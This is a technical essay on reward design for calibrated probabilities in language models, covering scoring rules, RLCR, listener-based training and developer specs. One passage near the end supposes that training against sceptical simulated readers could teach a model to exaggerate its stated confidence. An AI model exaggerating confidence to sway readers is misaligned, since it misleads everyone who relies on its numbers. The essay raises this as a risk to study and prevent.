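These recommendations rest on thin evidence. The main comparison has only one training run for each rule, and every run's results depend partly on chance. When the researchers trained three models on the log score and three on the Brier score, both groups had an average AUC of 0.7395, so the Brier-trained models' advantage in ranking single forecasts disappeared. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and a lower ECE (0.043 against 0.066). The difference in information and noise remained, but it is estimated with a statistical model, whereas the AUC measures ranking directly.

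The study also covers only one model and one set of questions, and the researchers didn't tune the training settings for each rule. The models' average reasoning length ranged from 363 tokens (pieces of words) to 2,692, so some used much more computation than others. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose software produced the questions. The company has an interest in showing that such training works, but no obvious interest in which scoring rule performs best.

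### What a critic, a forecaster and an adviser would need

If the weights represent decisions, a developer who knows how people will use a model can choose weights that match that use. How people use a critic's probabilities matters more than the fact that it is a critic. If a team's software raises an alarm above 10%, the weight should be concentrated around 10%, and Beta(2,8) is a reasonable choice. A team that reads the 50 riskiest changes needs only a correct ranking of the changes. A developer could reward ranking directly, but Tan and colleagues point out that one recent reward of this type isn't a proper scoring rule, so the resulting probabilities may not be truthful.

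The manager in the code-review example adds up the probabilities, and 800 of the changes are in the low-risk group, so the smallest probabilities have to be right. If a critic triples true probabilities of 20% and 0.5%, the Brier score penalizes the first error 1,600 times as much as the second, while the log score penalizes it about 73 times as much. The log score therefore gives this manager a much better reason to trust the total.

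The log score also suits a forecaster whose probabilities become Kelly bets, since it determines how fast the bettor's wealth grows. A trader who buys a fixed number of contracts needs a score that gives the most weight to probabilities near market prices. Many of those prices are close to 0% or 100%, which again favours the log score over one that gives most weight to probabilities near 50%. Turtel and colleagues limited all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% in training. This keeps the reward finite, but a model trained on the log score then gets no extra reward for distinguishing a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

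An adviser to the public has users with many different thresholds. If a developer knows nothing about them, even weights are a sensible start, and RLCR provides them. For medical or legal advice, relying on a wrong answer is usually worse than looking for another source, so the weight should move towards high thresholds. Wu and colleagues propose multiplying their weights by 2t or 3t² for such uses. They applied these weights to evaluation rather than training, with three older models:

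| Model | Mathematics, standard BAS | Mathematics, weight 3t² | Medicine, standard BAS | Medicine, weight 3t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Grok-3 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −5.06 | −13.61 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A score below 0 is worse than never answering. GPT-4o's mathematics score is so low because it solved only 11.7% of the problems and was extremely confident in many wrong answers. The heavier weights lowered every score but didn't change the order of the models in either subject, so a buyer choosing among these three would have picked the same one with either set of weights.

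An adviser may also need to state more than one probability. A doctor who hears that tuberculosis is 40% likely will want to know what else the patient might have. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR to train a model that gives several answers with a probability for each. On simulated patients with several plausible diagnoses, three answers from this model included 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its leading diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The multi-answer model is therefore better for choosing which tests to order, but worse for someone who will act on one diagnosis.

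### Truthful numbers, important thresholds or good decisions

These possibilities suggest three aims for a developer. One is to train for truthful probabilities everywhere and let the user weigh the consequences of errors. Another is to keep the probabilities truthful but put more weight on accuracy near the thresholds that matter. A third is to reward the model for what a user believes or does after reading its answer.

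Truthful probabilities are the safest aim when the developer doesn't know who will use the number, because each user can apply their own threshold. Developers can pursue this aim without expecting models to achieve it. Models trained with RLCR still have calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, and users will still need records to recalibrate the numbers.

Weighting the thresholds appears to improve on this at no cost, since the truth is still the best report as long as every threshold has some weight. It should help a model with limited ability to concentrate on the distinctions that matter, as it did for the breast-cancer model that Flores and colleagues trained with a focus on the 2% threshold. But Turtel and colleagues' results show that it can fail. They scored their models under both beta rules, where a lower penalty is better:

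| Trained on | Penalty under Beta(2,8) | Penalty under Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.0993 | 0.1093 |
| Brier | 0.0996 | 0.1078 |
| Spherical | 0.1017 | 0.1094 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1003 | 0.1107 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1093 | 0.1113 |

The model trained on Beta(8,8) scored worst of the five, even on Beta(8,8) itself. This is probably because the Beta(8,8) reward hardly changes when a forecast moves from 5% to 15%, so a model learns little from the many questions with low probabilities. The model trained on Beta(2,8) scored slightly worse on Beta(2,8) than the models trained on the log or Brier score. With a single forecast per question, the Beta(2,8) model came out ahead (0.0976, versus 0.0991 for the log-trained model), so the differences may be due to chance. A developer who cares about a particular threshold should train one model with a rule focused on that threshold and another with a broad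 rule, then choose the one that performs better at the threshold.

People often misjudge a model's confidence from its wording. Training on the listener's response addresses this problem, which neither of these aims does. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had one model answer trivia questions and another, playing the listener, decide whether to accept each answer. Training favoured responses that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The trained models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong. In a test with people, participants accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after the model was trained this way, and as many right answers as before.

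A listener who accepts or rejects an answer applies only one threshold. A model trained on those decisions needs only to sound convincing above that threshold and doubtful below it, which is too coarse for a user whose threshold is much higher. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training on a reader's probabilities instead. The model writes a passage with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance", and a simulated reader uses it to give probabilities for the answers to related questions. The model's reward is a proper score of those probabilities, so it covers every threshold.

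The numbers the model learns to state then depend on how the simulated reader behaves. Suppose the true probability is 70%. If the reader takes stated probabilities at face value, the best number to state is 70%. If the reader starts at 40% and moves only halfway towards the model's number, the best number is 100%. Listener training with realistic, sceptical readers could therefore teach the model the exaggeration described in the previous section, even if no developer intended it, and mislead everyone who believes the model. A developer can prevent this by training the wording on a simulated reader who takes it at face value, and then testing the model on real people.

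I would therefore make truthful probabilities the default, and use the listener to check that the words convey them.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask a model to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to do so more readily when a mistake could have serious consequences. The model should preferably use ordinary language unless the user asks for numbers. Anthropic's constitution asks its Claude models to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. That would rule out exaggerating confidence to persuade a sceptical user, even for the user's own good.

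The Model Spec also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. RLCR and any reward built from positive weights on thresholds put them in the same order. The doubled Brier penalty does not, because it gives a right answer with a stated probability of 10% a lower score (−0.62) than a wrong answer with a stated probability of 50% (−0.50). The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one, which depends on the weights a developer chooses.
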